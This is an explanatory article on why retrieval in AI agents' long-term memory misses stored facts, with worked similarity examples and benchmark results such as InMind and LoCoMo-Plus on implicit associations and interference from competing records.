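# Retrieval failures in the long-term memory of AI agents, and their effects on belief and action

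## What long-term agent memory is and how recall can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads a message or a tool's output and chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file. Long-term memory lets the agent use information from earlier conversations or tasks, such as one from last month. In most current systems, it consists of written records kept outside the model in a *memory store*, and a search that retrieves some of them when a new question arrives. Sometimes the search fails to retrieve a relevant record even though it is intact in the store. The agent then answers as if it had never learned the information, or uses another record that the search retrieved instead.

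### Why an agent needs a store

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It has only its weights, which stay fixed after training, and its *context window*, the text it can process at one time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as episodic, meaning that it receives a task, calls its tools, answers, and resets. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that re-reads the same README every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

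Pasting the whole history into the context window may well be the best option when the history is short. But windows are finite and long prompts cost more, and Du also points to evidence that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. He reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones, completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context replaced an active memory system. That gap is specific to particular models and tasks, and it could shrink. Still, an agent that runs for months has to select what it reads, and errors arise in that selection.

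### One record, four stages

Suppose a user planning dinners with an assistant mentions that a friend, Maya, stops breathing if she eats peanuts. For that fact to help next month, the assistant has to write it to memory, keep it, retrieve it and use it.

The first step is writing, in which the system decides whether to record anything and in what words. Some systems copy the original sentence, but many have a language model shorten it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests memory systems for separate kinds of failure, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which omits the most important fact, that the allergy is life-threatening.

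Then the store has to keep the record through later updates. Systems merge, overwrite and delete records as new ones come in, and they make mistakes. In another example from Garg and colleagues, a system rejects "Dan likes burgers" because it seems to contradict "Dan likes pizza". The opposite mistake is to keep the pizza record after Dan has stopped liking pizza. A *stale memory* is a record that was true when the system wrote it but no longer is.

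Retrieval starts from a *cue*, usually the user's question or the agent's current situation. The system compares the cue with the records and copies a few of them into the context window. The language model that reads them, called the *reader model*, then has to pick out the record about peanuts and act on it.

Du writes the agent's action at step t as aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ), where xₜ is the current input, gₜ is the agent's active goals, and R(Mₜ, xₜ) is what the agent retrieves from its memory Mₜ using that input. In this formula, memory affects the action only through R, so a record that R leaves out has the same effect on the action as a record that does not exist, at least for that step.

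### How a search ranks records

Most systems search by meaning. A separate model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The system makes one embedding for each record and one for the cue, then compares them, typically by *cosine similarity*:

cos(q, r) = (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(r₁² + … + rₙ²))

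Here q is the cue's list and r is the record's. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a readable meaning. A toy version could use three numbers that stand loosely for food, health and scheduling, with the list (2, 0, 1) for the question "What should I cook for Maya on Friday?"

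| Record | Toy embedding | Cosine similarity | Words in common with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya loves Thai noodles | (1, 0, 0) | 0.89 | Maya |
| Maya returns the projector on Friday | (0, 0, 1) | 0.45 | Maya, on, Friday |
| Maya stops breathing if she eats peanuts | (1, 2, 0) | 0.40 | Maya |

For the peanut record, the numerator is 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×0 = 2 and the denominator is √5 × √5 = 5, so the score is 0.40. *Top-k retrieval* returns the k records with the highest scores. With k = 2, the reader model gets the noodle and projector records, and it may reasonably suggest pad thai, which normally comes with peanuts.

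Keyword scoring is the older method, and many systems run it alongside embeddings because it is good at exact names and error codes. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word w that the cue and the record share:

score(q, r) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (c + 1) / (f + c × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

In this formula, f is the number of times the word occurs in the record, L is the record's length, L̄ is the average length, and c and b are constants that limit how much repetition and length count. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. For a word that occurs in n of N records, it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). "Friday" occurs in one of the three records and gets 0.98, while "Maya" occurs in all three and gets 0.13. The projector record therefore ranks first by a wide margin, and the noodle record ranks second because it is shorter than the peanut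 record. The peanut record comes last under both methods, so combining them would not have helped Maya.

Setting k to 3 would solve the problem in this example, but a working store may hold thousands of records. Garg and colleagues found that retrieving more records brought little improvement and in several cases made answers worse.

### What systems put in the store

The simplest design stores the raw conversation in chunks. Nothing is lost in rewriting, but the chunks are long and mix the useful sentence with everything around it. Other systems extract facts. Mem0, one of the four systems Garg and colleagues tested, uses a language model to extract single statements and then add, update or delete them individually. Summaries condense more, reducing a session or a month to a paragraph. Du warns that each round of summarizing tends to drop rarely mentioned details, such as the instruction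 "never call the production database directly", which could be gone by the third round.

Linked notes and graphs store connections as well as content. A-MEM writes notes that link to one another. StructMem builds a graph of people, things and relations, and retrieves the part around whatever the question names. Following links can fail in its own ways. All these designs also rewrite what they store, which is called *consolidation*, and this can make a fact harder to find even though it is still in memory. *Memory Tax* (2026) shows this for evidence that a system has split up, diluted or rephrased.

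An *always-visible profile* is a short text about the user or the task that the system places in the context every time, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. If the peanut allergy had been in Maya's friend's profile, the ranking above would not have mattered. The profile has to stay short, though, because one that held everything would be as long as the full history.

Widely used assistants combine some form of profile with search. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps, and its improved memory continually updates a broader summary of relevant context. It searches the user's history only when past context seems likely to help, and it does not retain every detail. An earlier version relied on notes that ChatGPT took during the conversation, mostly when given a strong hint such as "remember". OpenAI's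 *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the present system, says that this approach missed anything that had not been written down and that the notes went stale. A background process now assembles the memory from many conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the company's assistant, Claude, saves individual topics as the user chats. It also has a separate search over past chats, which appears in the conversation as a tool call. The clearest example of an always-visible profile is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says each session starts with a fresh context window, into which the program loads an instruction file and the agent's own notes. It loads only the beginning of the notes, up to a limit that Anthropic put at 200 lines or 25 kilobytes in May 2026.

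### Null, partial and biased recall

Recall failures differ in what the search returns. In *null recall*, it returns nothing useful even though the needed record is in the store. Du gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant, "Why did that crash?" The answer is in a crash log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question. Null recall seldom produces an empty result, because a top-k search returns k records as long as the store holds that many. In this example, the search might return an old chat about a car accident.

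*Partial recall* means that the agent retrieves only some of the records it needs, or retrieves a record with details missing. One test question from Garg and colleagues asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. The user has mentioned a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in separate conversations, and if a search finds only two of them, the packing list looks complete but leaves one out. *RippleMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system to address partial recall, treats recall as the recovery of a whole set of evidence, because the support for one answer is often scattered across several interactions. The dinner search was also partial recall, because it found Maya's taste in food but missed her allergy.

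*Biased recall* is a system's tendency, across many searches, to favour some kinds of record over others that matter as much or more. For example, some systems add a recency bonus to the similarity score. If the bonus is large, an assistant will keep ranking last week's takeaway orders above an allergy the user mentioned two years ago. A single bad ranking could be an accident, but the scoring rule is at fault if old records are ranked too low every time.

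Several other failures look the same to the person who gets the bad dinner suggestion. The system may never have saved the record. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save health topics by default, so it remembers a gluten allergy for meal planning only if the user has switched that on. Or someone may have deleted the record, though OpenAI warns that deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

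The answer can also be wrong when retrieval works. In a *utilization failure*, the record reaches the reader model, which ignores or misapplies it. If a memory is stale, the reader model can use it correctly and still give a wrong answer because the record is out of date. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes an assistant that stored "Atlas targets December 15" and repeats that date a week after the official project system moved the target to November 18.

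To tell these failures apart, one has to look inside the store. Garg and colleagues give a judge model the question, the right answer, the full store and the retrieved records. The judge checks, in order, whether the store contains any trace of the information, whether the critical details are intact, whether the record was among the top k retrieved, and whether the reader model used it. The first check that fails shows where the failure occurred. The first check is deliberately lenient. If "deathly allergic to peanuts" was stored as "allergic to peanuts", the information counts as present, and the loss of "deathly" is classed as a summarization failure. *MemAudit* (2026) makes a coarser comparison between supplying the entire store and searching it normally. On most of the systems it tested, recovery of facts that users had disclosed was roughly 8 to 18 percentage points lower with normal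 search.

### Where the distinction comes from

Decades before anyone built an AI agent, psychologists distinguished what a person's memory holds from what the person can recall at a given moment. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of up to 48 words to Toronto high-school students and analysed the results of 929 of them. A category name came before each word or small group of words, as in "crimes: treason, theft". At the test, half of each class got a sheet listing the category names, and the other half got a sheet with only numbered blank lines.

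Everyone in a class had heard the same list in the same way, so any difference between the halves had to arise at recall. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with category names recalled 19.8 more words, an advantage of 126%. When the other students got the names on a second try, they also recalled more on nearly every list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether students could simply have guessed typical members of a category, such as typical crimes. On a list where the gap was only 1.7 words, they estimated that guessing would explain about 0.16 of a word. They concluded that the missing words had been *available* in memory without being *accessible*. In this kind of failure, called *cue-dependent forgetting*, the memory is there but the present cue does not bring it up.

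In Thomson and Tulving's (1970) *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, people learned words next to weakly related ones, such as BLACK next to "train". When tested with the same weak cues, they recalled about 18 of 24 words. When the experimenters switched without warning to strong associates such as "white", recall dropped to between 5 and 6 words, no better than with no cue. Strong cues did help somewhat in an earlier experiment in the same paper, but overall the results favour the idea that a cue works if it was stored in memory together with the item.

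Similarity search relies on something closer to the view Thomson and Tulving argued against, that a strong general association is enough for recall. An embedding model will probably place "white" near "black" whatever was happening when the system wrote the record. Unless the record's text mentions the train, "train" is a poor cue for it.

Human and agent memory differ in other ways too. Tulving had to infer what his students still had in memory, whereas a developer can read an agent's whole store. Human recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which people tried to recall a list three times in a row, and only about half of the words came back on all three attempts. Someone who can't recall a name at lunch may remember it by dinner. An agent that sends the same cue to an unchanged store will generally get the same records, so waiting does not help.

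Probably the most important difference is that people often sense that they know something they cannot recall, whereas a plain top-k search gives no such signal. Koriat (1993) argues that this feeling comes from fragments that surface during the attempt to remember, not from direct access to what is stored. The feeling can therefore be wrong, but it gives a person a reason to keep trying or to ask someone. The closest equivalent in a top-k search is the similarity score, and a developer can tell the agent to distrust a search whose best score is low. That rule would probably not have flagged the search in the dinner example, where the best score was 0.89, for the noodles.

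## When the needed memory does not resemble the question

In the dinner example, the question and the peanut record both mentioned Maya, and a longer list of results would have included the record. Some questions share nothing with the record they depend on. A user might ask whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, weeks after mentioning that they own a cat. Many lilies are toxic to cats, so the answer should change, but the question about flowers has no topic in common with the record about the cat.

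### The assumption behind similarity search

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, call such a pair an *implicit association*. The agent needs the record to answer safely or correctly, but the record differs greatly from the question in wording and topic, and a piece of background knowledge connects the two. They argue that memory systems assume what they call the *retrieval hypothesis*: if an agent needs a memory to answer a question, some relevance score computed from the question alone can find it.

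The assumption is reasonable for "What am I allergic to?", because the question names the topic of the record. It fails for the lilies because the connecting fact, that lilies poison cats, is in neither text. The reader model probably learned that fact in training, but it reads only the records that the search has already selected, so it can't use the fact to help select them.

A system could avoid this problem by having a language model compare every record with every question. Li and colleagues concede that the hypothesis would then be trivially true, but such a system would lose the savings in computation that are the reason for using search. They therefore apply the hypothesis only to scores that take little computation, such as cosine similarity. How badly it fails for these scores is an empirical question, because embedding models also learn some knowledge of the world.

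### A tree-nut allergy and a macaron recipe

In their main example, a user tells an assistant, "I have a tree nut allergy." Many conversations later, the user writes, "I want to try making macarons this weekend. Any good recipes?" Standard macarons contain almond flour.

The system embeds the request as it stands. An embedding model will probably place it near other texts about baking, desserts and weekend plans, and the allergy near texts about health. Keyword scoring doesn't help either, because the only word the two messages share is "I". "Almond" occurs in neither message and first comes up when the reader model writes the list of ingredients, after the search has ended.

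Li and colleagues tried this on xMemory, a research system that stores both episodes and extracted facts. When asked directly, it correctly recalled the allergy, added that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix, and listed almonds among the nuts to avoid. For the macaron request, it gave a recipe that starts with 110 grams of almond flour and did not mention the allergy. The recipe did include a mango and white chocolate filling to suit the user's "mango obsession". The search had probably found a record of the user's tastes and missed the allergy, just as the dinner search found Maya's noodles.

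When the researchers put the allergy directly into the context, the reader model (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) first warned that classic macarons are unsafe for this user, then offered a nut-free meringue version.

### Building the benchmark

A bad recipe could have several explanations. For example, the system might have lost the fact about the user, or the model might not know what is in a macaron. Li and colleagues built InMind, a benchmark of 125 tasks published in July 2026, to distinguish between such explanations. Each task contains a fact about the user, a direct question that asks for the fact, an indirect question whose answer should change because of the fact, and an explanation of how the fact and the indirect question are connected.

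They started from public sources such as allergen guidance, immigration rules and product recalls, to avoid relying on connections that a language model would find obvious. They sampled 3,380 passages across ten areas of life, in proportions taken from an Anthropic analysis of the topics on which people ask for personal guidance. A language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, read one passage at a time and wrote a task if the passage supported one. The model was told not to give away the later topic in the user's message, and not to name the fact or an obvious synonym in the indirect question. This produced 1,000 candidate tasks.

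The researchers then discarded 700 candidates in which BM25 or a small embedding model, MiniLM, found an obvious match between the fact and the indirect question. A language model removed facts that contradicted the background conversation, such as a cat in a household without pets. Human experts checked that each link was correct, that it changed the answer, and that no obvious clue remained. This left 113 tasks, and the team added 12 written by experts. None of the filters used any memory system's answers.

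In one task, the user has a pending application for US permanent residence and asks about a short trip to Canada. Leaving without advance permission could jeopardize the application. In another task, the user has a two-year-old and asks how to make corn kernels taste good, although whole kernels are a choking risk.

Li and colleagues placed every fact at the end of the ninth session in the same history of 47 chat sessions. The memory systems processed the remaining 38 sessions before receiving the direct and indirect questions. The researchers tested six memory systems, plus plain retrieval of the five best-matching chunks of raw conversation. They ran each with MiniLM, an embedding model that represents text as a list of 384 numbers, and with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which uses 3,072.

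### What the controls rule out

The table gives percentages of the 125 tasks. Each pair lists the small embedding model first and the large one second. *Target recall* is the share of indirect questions for which the needed fact reached the reader model's context. A judge model decided whether the fact was there, without seeing the answer.

| Setup | Direct question correct | Target recall | Fact applied to indirect question |
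|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in context | not applicable | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 92.0 / 97.6 | 0.8 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 16.0 |
| A-RAG | 97.6 / 93.6 | 5.6 / 11.2 | 4.8 / 7.2 |
| xMemory | 84.8 / 91.2 | 3.2 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.0 / 76.8 | 2.4 / 6.4 | 3.2 / 6.4 |
| A-Mem | 99.2 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 12.0 | 6.4 / 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 93.6 / 96.0 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 5.6 |
| MemoryOS | 87.2 / 96.8 | 2.4 / 7.2 | 8.0 / 14.4 |

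Placing the fact in context tests whether the model has the information needed to connect it to the task. GPT-5-mini applied the fact in 105 of 125 tasks (84.0%), so a lack of that information explains at most a small part of the failures.

The direct questions test whether the facts are still stored. With the larger embedding, A-Mem answered all of them correctly, so the facts had survived 38 further sessions and could still be retrieved with a suitable cue. Mem0 failed about a quarter of the direct questions, so storage problems may explain some of its failures on the indirect questions, but its score on those was far lower still.

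Target recall shows that the facts were lost during the search, which returned them between 0.8% and 12.0% of the time for indirect questions. The best memory system applied the fact in 14.4% of tasks, slightly below the 16.0% for plain retrieval with the larger embedding. The memory systems tested included HippoRAG 2, which searches a graph of linked facts, so links between records did not solve the problem here.

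Another possible explanation was a weak embedding model. The larger one raised target recall in all six systems, but the number of facts applied changed by only a few tasks in each, rising in five and falling in HippoRAG 2. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more associations from text, so it places grapefruit, for example, a little closer to the drugs it interacts with. That works only where people have written about the two things together often enough. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) reports an independent retest with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, another large embedding model, which placed the fact among the top ten results for 96.8% of direct questions and 5.6% of indirect ones.

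### How much weight the scores can bear

GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers, which Li and colleagues consider the most serious weakness of the study. Under the judge's instructions, an answer counts as applying the fact only if the fact was in the context, so no system should score higher on application than on target recall. In the table, however, plain retrieval scored almost 10 points higher on application. When an expert checked 100 of these application judgments, 15 were wrong, and in all 15 the judge gave credit when it should not have. In a typical case, it credited a macaron recipe that ended with a general warning about almonds and eggs, although the recipe was written without any knowledge of the user's allergy.

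The true rate of memory use is therefore probably lower than the table suggests. But a general warning can still protect the user. Li and colleagues also rescored the answers, ignoring what was in the context. By that measure, 18.4% to 29.6% of the retrieval systems' answers contained the needed advice, against 85.6% when the fact was in context. The gap narrows to 56 points at best, still much too large for judging errors of this size to explain.

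The result also may not generalize to other subjects, because most InMind tasks concern health, wellness or safety, where a wrong answer is easy to recognize. InMind has no penalty for unnecessary warnings either, so an agent that attached every known fact about the user to every answer could do very well and still be unpleasant to use. In one task, an assistant is supposed to raise a possible conflict of interest when a user who has just accepted a job at Google asks about buying Apple stock, which some users would find tiresome.

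The benchmark also doesn't measure how common these cases are. The researchers deliberately threw out the 700 candidates that a similarity search had a fair chance of finding, so low target recall is partly built in. They have shown that such cases exist in many areas of life, that the reader model could have handled most of them if given the needed memory, and that the searches they tested almost never retrieved it. Someone would have to study real conversations to find out how often this happens to a typical user.

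### Indirect cues in ordinary conversation

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested links that depend on a person's situation rather than on specialist facts. In one example, a user is preparing for an important exam and wants to minimize distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start watching a popular new TV series. The benchmark has 401 such questions, about causes, states, goals and values. As with InMind, a language model wrote the pairs, similarity filters removed the easy ones, and people checked the rest.

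Three memory systems scored between 14.9% and 17.2%, and plain retrieval scored between 12.3% and 15.6%. Language models that had the entire conversation in their context did little better, at 9.6% to 26.1%. This result complicates the lesson from InMind, whose in-context test gave the model the decisive fact with almost no other text. When the fact is somewhere in a long conversation, a model can have it in context and still not connect it to the question.

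Scores on LoCoMo-Plus vary so much between papers that only comparisons within a paper mean much. GPT-4.1 scored 18.6% with the full conversation in the original tests, while Shi, running the official code, got 44.9% from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.6% for its own system and 31.7% for the strongest competitor, and *PreCoMem* (2026) reports 22.4% for a system published a month later. LoCoMo-Plus is less extreme than InMind. Shi found that two current embedding models left only 33% to 43% of the goal and value records out of the top ten.

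### Guessing the connection

An agent can search repeatedly and still fail to use the record it needs. In A-RAG, a language model plans the search, tries keywords and embeddings, reads the results and can repeat the process up to fifteen times. On InMind, A-RAG applied the needed fact in only 4.8% of tasks with the small embedding model and 7.2% with the large one.

Li and colleagues use the lilies to explain why. An agent might search for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?", but no stored record resembles that question. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" works, but to think of that, the agent has to remember that lilies are toxic to cats and pick out cats from everything else that lilies might endanger, including toddlers and allergic housemates. It has to do this before anything in the store confirms its guesses.

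This is probably too pessimistic about common risks. A developer could instruct an agent to look up allergies before it suggests a recipe, and that would have caught the macaron suggestion. The researchers ran A-RAG with its default question-answering prompt, so their result doesn't show what such an instruction would achieve. Such instructions get harder to write as the links become more obscure, but a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, might guess more of those links unaided.

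Several methods do this guessing systematically. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) has a language model predict the steps that might follow from a request and search the store with each one. The model then predicts the steps again using the results. For the macarons, a step such as "buy almond flour" would be a much better cue than the original request. The method needs extra model calls for every question. An older technique, HyDE, has a model write a hypothetical text that would answer the question and searches with that text. Shi found that HyDE scored 41.9% on LoCoMo-Plus, against 39.7% for searching with the user's words, a difference that was not statistically significant.

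A system can also guess, when it saves a record, which questions or situations the record will be relevant to. In document search, *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stores each passage under questions it might answer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to memory in *T-Mem*, which saves each record with triggers, or future situations in which it could matter. For a colleague's seafood allergy, one trigger is choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. T-Mem scored 74.8% on LoCoMo-Plus, and 52.6% without the triggers attached to whole scenes.

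That result calls for caution. When Shi reran T-Mem under the official protocol, it scored 33.7%, although Shi also passed fewer scenes to the reader model than T-Mem does by default. The triggers most like the macaron case, which attach to single facts, made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues say LoCoMo-Plus can't measure the value of these triggers because its clues are short dialogues. Building the whole memory, including triggers, took about 969 model calls per conversation. Retrieving a record still depends on ordinary similarity if none of its triggers covers the situation, and the relevant situations are hard to list in full. A tree-nut allergy, for example, matters for macarons, pesto, marzipan and some shampoos.

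*Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) avoids model calls at question time by keeping a ledger of the user's commitments, such as an invoice due on the fifteenth. When a date arrives or a condition is met, the system raises the scores of the linked records. But it multiplies the similarity score by the boost, so a record can rise only if it was already a plausible match. The method would therefore help more with an invoice that partly matches the request than with an allergy that has almost no similarity to it.

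### Training the search

A system could learn which memories belong together instead of guessing each link. *Predictive Associative Memory* (Dury, 2026) builds on the observation that a damp staircase can remind someone of a fall because the two once occurred close together, though they look nothing alike. Dury trained a small neural network to predict, from one moment in an agent's history, which other moments happened within five time steps of it. The history came from an artificial world of 20 rooms, in which moments in different rooms have dissimilar embeddings. When the associated moments were in different rooms, the network placed 42.1% of them in its top 20, while cosine similarity placed none. Shuffling the order of events cut the figure to 4.4%, so the network had learned from timing.

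The method learned only the links it was trained on, though. When Dury withheld a fifth of the moments as starting points during training, recall from those moments was zero. Dury considers this correct for a memory of personal experience, since nobody should remember an association they never formed. But the method therefore could not have connected the allergy to the macarons, because the two had never come up together in the user's life.

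Shi tries to get past this by learning from many lives at once. A language model wrote simulated people's earlier statements, along with later remarks that should bring each statement to mind without hinting at it. Shi then used these pairs to train an adapted copy of an embedding model. The score for a question q and a record m is

s(q, m) = cos(E(q), E(m)) + cos(E′(q), E(m))

where E is the original model and E′ is the trained copy. The first term keeps ordinary similarity and the second adds the learned association. Only the question passes through E′, so the system can keep the embeddings it has already stored.

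In one LoCoMo-Plus item, a man takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding and, a month later, gets everyone dancing at the office party. When the search query was the party, the original model ranked the lessons 39th and the trained version ranked them first. Across LoCoMo-Plus, training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 52.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations stayed close to 59%. The gain is substantial for a search that makes no language-model calls, but nearly half of the LoCoMo-Plus answers were still wrong. The simulated lives also reflect a language model's version of a typical life, so the trained model may still miss unusual links.

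Many systems try to improve search results with a second model, a *reranker*, which reorders them by how well each one matches the question. On LoCoMo-Plus, one reranker lowered Shi's score from 52.4% to 40.9% and another lowered it to 31.9%, because the right record doesn't match the question in these cases.

Other researchers train the agent that runs the searches. In *MemRetriever*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between searching in several directions at once, searching for one missing detail, and discarding irrelevant results. They rewarded it for finding new evidence and for correct final answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, answer accuracy was 83.0% with this model and 80.5% with a plain search that returns the top five results. On LongMemEval, a similar benchmark, the figures were 81.9% and 77.2%.

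These gains matter for questions whose evidence is scattered, such as how many volunteer activities a user has taken part in. They are little evidence that MemRetriever would help in the macaron example. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on InMind, and the prompt they used to create its training examples forbids outside knowledge. That rule helps keep answers faithful to the record, but an agent needs outside knowledge to connect macarons with nuts.

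### Keeping the fact in view

The remaining option is to stop relying on search to find such facts. Li and colleagues tested this with an always-visible profile, a single text file of at most 200 lines and 25,000 bytes, about the limit Claude Code applies to its notes. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote the file, with instructions to keep a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user.

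With this file, GPT-5-mini applied the fact in 68.8% of tasks, compared with 16.0% for the best search and 84.0% with the fact placed directly in context. It answered 98.4% of the direct questions, so the fact was in the file almost every time. Most of the remaining errors were therefore utilization failures. Some would have happened anyway, since the model failed 16.0% of tasks even with the fact directly in context. The other 15 points or so probably occurred because one line among many is easy to overlook.

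The comparison is not fully controlled. Besides always being visible, the file differs from the other systems in its format and in the model that writes it, and its instructions happen to favour the kind of fact that InMind asks about. MemoryOS shows how much the choice of facts matters. It also puts a user profile into every context, yet the needed fact reached the reader model in at most 7.2% of its indirect questions. MemoryOS decides what to promote partly by how much a memory is used, so it may pass over an allergy that a user mentions only once. Guo and colleagues also give the reader model a standing summary of each speaker's traits, and removing it lowered their system's score on LoCoMo-Plus by only one point.

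So the hard part is choosing what goes into the profile, which Li and colleagues call *routing*. Two hundred lines were enough for 47 sessions, but a person who uses an assistant for years will generate more facts than would fit, and each new line makes the others easier to miss. A user's cat may not seem worth recording until the user asks about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Rewriting the file also requires a model call after every session.

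A profile also creates a privacy risk because it puts all its facts into every conversation, even one about fixing a spreadsheet, whereas a search exposes only a few records at a time. The facts most worth including are often the most sensitive, and InMind has tasks about domestic violence, immigration status and medical conditions. Because of this risk, Li and colleagues decline to recommend their file for real use. An assistant that doesn't save health topics by default, such as Claude, protects the user's privacy but would also leave out the nut allergy.

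### Why asking an agent what it remembers is a poor test

People usually check whether an assistant has remembered something by asking it directly, but "What am I allergic to?" contains the cue that the macaron request lacks. With the larger embedding, A-Mem answered 100.0% of the direct questions in InMind but applied the same facts to only 9.6% of the indirect ones. A user who had tested the assistant's memory with direct questions would have had good reason to trust it, and the recipe would not have shown that a record was missing.

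A better test is to request something that the fact should change, without mentioning the fact. The request should be made in a new conversation so that the answer can't come from earlier messages. For example, a user with a nut allergy could ask for a macaron recipe. A line such as "be careful if anyone has allergies" is weak evidence of retrieval, because a model can write it without having retrieved anything about the user. The answer has to take account of this user's allergy, for instance by leaving out the almond flour.

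## When similar memories crowd out the right one

The macaron request had almost nothing in common with the record it depended on. The question about dinner for Maya resembles the record of her peanut allergy, but other records resemble the question more, and their number grows as the user keeps talking to the agent. Suppose the agent stores the record "Maya brought a lemon tart on Friday", with the toy embedding (1, 0, 1). Its cosine similarity to the question is 0.95, so it ranks first. The allergy record is unchanged and still scores 0.40, but it drops from third place to fourth.

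Psychologists call this *interference*. A *competitor* is a stored record that resembles the needed one closely enough to take its place in the results. Because a search returns only a few records, competitors can make an agent lose access to an old record that no one has deleted or changed.

### How the odds fall as a store grows

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, give a formula for the chance R that a record keeps its place:

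R = exp(−μ × Λ)

Here μ is the chance that a new record lands close enough to compete, and Λ is the expected number of new records, so μΛ is the expected number of competitors. If records arrive independently, the number of competitors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly j competitors is e^(−μΛ) × (μΛ)^j / j!. Setting j to 0 gives the formula, so R is the chance that no competitor has arrived.

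That is the right quantity for a search that returns one record. A search that returns k records can tolerate k − 1 competitors, so its chance of success is the sum of the Poisson probabilities from 0 to k − 1. With μ = 0.001, the figures are:

| New records | Expected competitors | One record returned | Five returned | Ten returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
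| 5,000 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.440 | 0.968 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.029 | 0.458 |

After 5,000 new records have arrived, returning five records instead of one raises the chance of success from under 1% to 44%. Returning more records delays the loss, but any fixed number eventually becomes too small as the store grows.

The value 0.001 is only an illustration, and μ will vary within one store. If a user talks about food every day, a fact about food will have many competitors, while the user's passport number may have almost none.

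Test results differ on how much retrieving more records helps. Garg and colleagues found little benefit, but *Memanto* (2026), which tests its authors' own memory system, reports that going from 10 records to 100 raised the LongMemEval score by 28.4 percentage points. The benefit presumably depends on how often the needed record ranks just below the cut-off and how well the reader model handles the extra text.

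### Forgetting curves from crowding

Barman and colleagues argue in two papers that any memory organized by meaning will forget, and the formula is part of that argument. All five authors work at the company Sentra, one of them also at MIT, and they declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these experiments. They stored 1,000 facts dated across 30 simulated days and searched for them on day 30. The system multiplied each fact's similarity score by a factor that shrank with the fact's age. They then fitted a power law to the results, in which the share of facts retrieved falls in proportion to t^(−b) as the age t increases.

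With the age factor but no competing sentences in the store, the paper reports a forgetting exponent b of about 0.009, so doubling a fact's age reduced retrieval by 0.6%. With 10,000 competing sentences, b rose to 0.460, and each doubling reduced retrieval by about 27%. The human value is around 0.5. The paper concludes that crowding, not the passage of time, causes the forgetting.

The resemblance to human memory is weak evidence. Barman and colleagues state that the exponent comes from tuned settings, and it ranged from 0.342 to 0.823 across five runs. In a related test with different settings, 10,000 competitors from the same Wikipedia articles as the targets produced an exponent of only 0.105.

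The simulated cues also differ from real questions. In this kind of test, the cue is a copy of the needed record's embedding with random noise added. Without the noise, the cue would match its record perfectly and no competitor could outrank it, so the amount of forgetting depends heavily on how much noise the experimenters add. A user's question differs from the record in less random ways, so the exponents are a poor guide to how fast a real assistant would forget. The finding that adding competitors makes retrieval worse is a much more plausible guide, since it held at nearly every setting where retrieval could get worse.

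In 3.66% of searches, the right record ranked between 2nd and 20th. Barman and colleagues compare these near-misses to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. An agent that returned the top 20 records would have found the right one in each case.

### How many dimensions an embedding uses

An embedding with 1,024 numbers would seem to have plenty of room for separate memories. But if the numbers tend to rise and fall together, records spread out in far fewer directions. One measure of this is the *effective dimension*:

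d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the embeddings along one direction, meaning how widely they spread that way. If three directions have equal variance, d is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is 100 / 66, or about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

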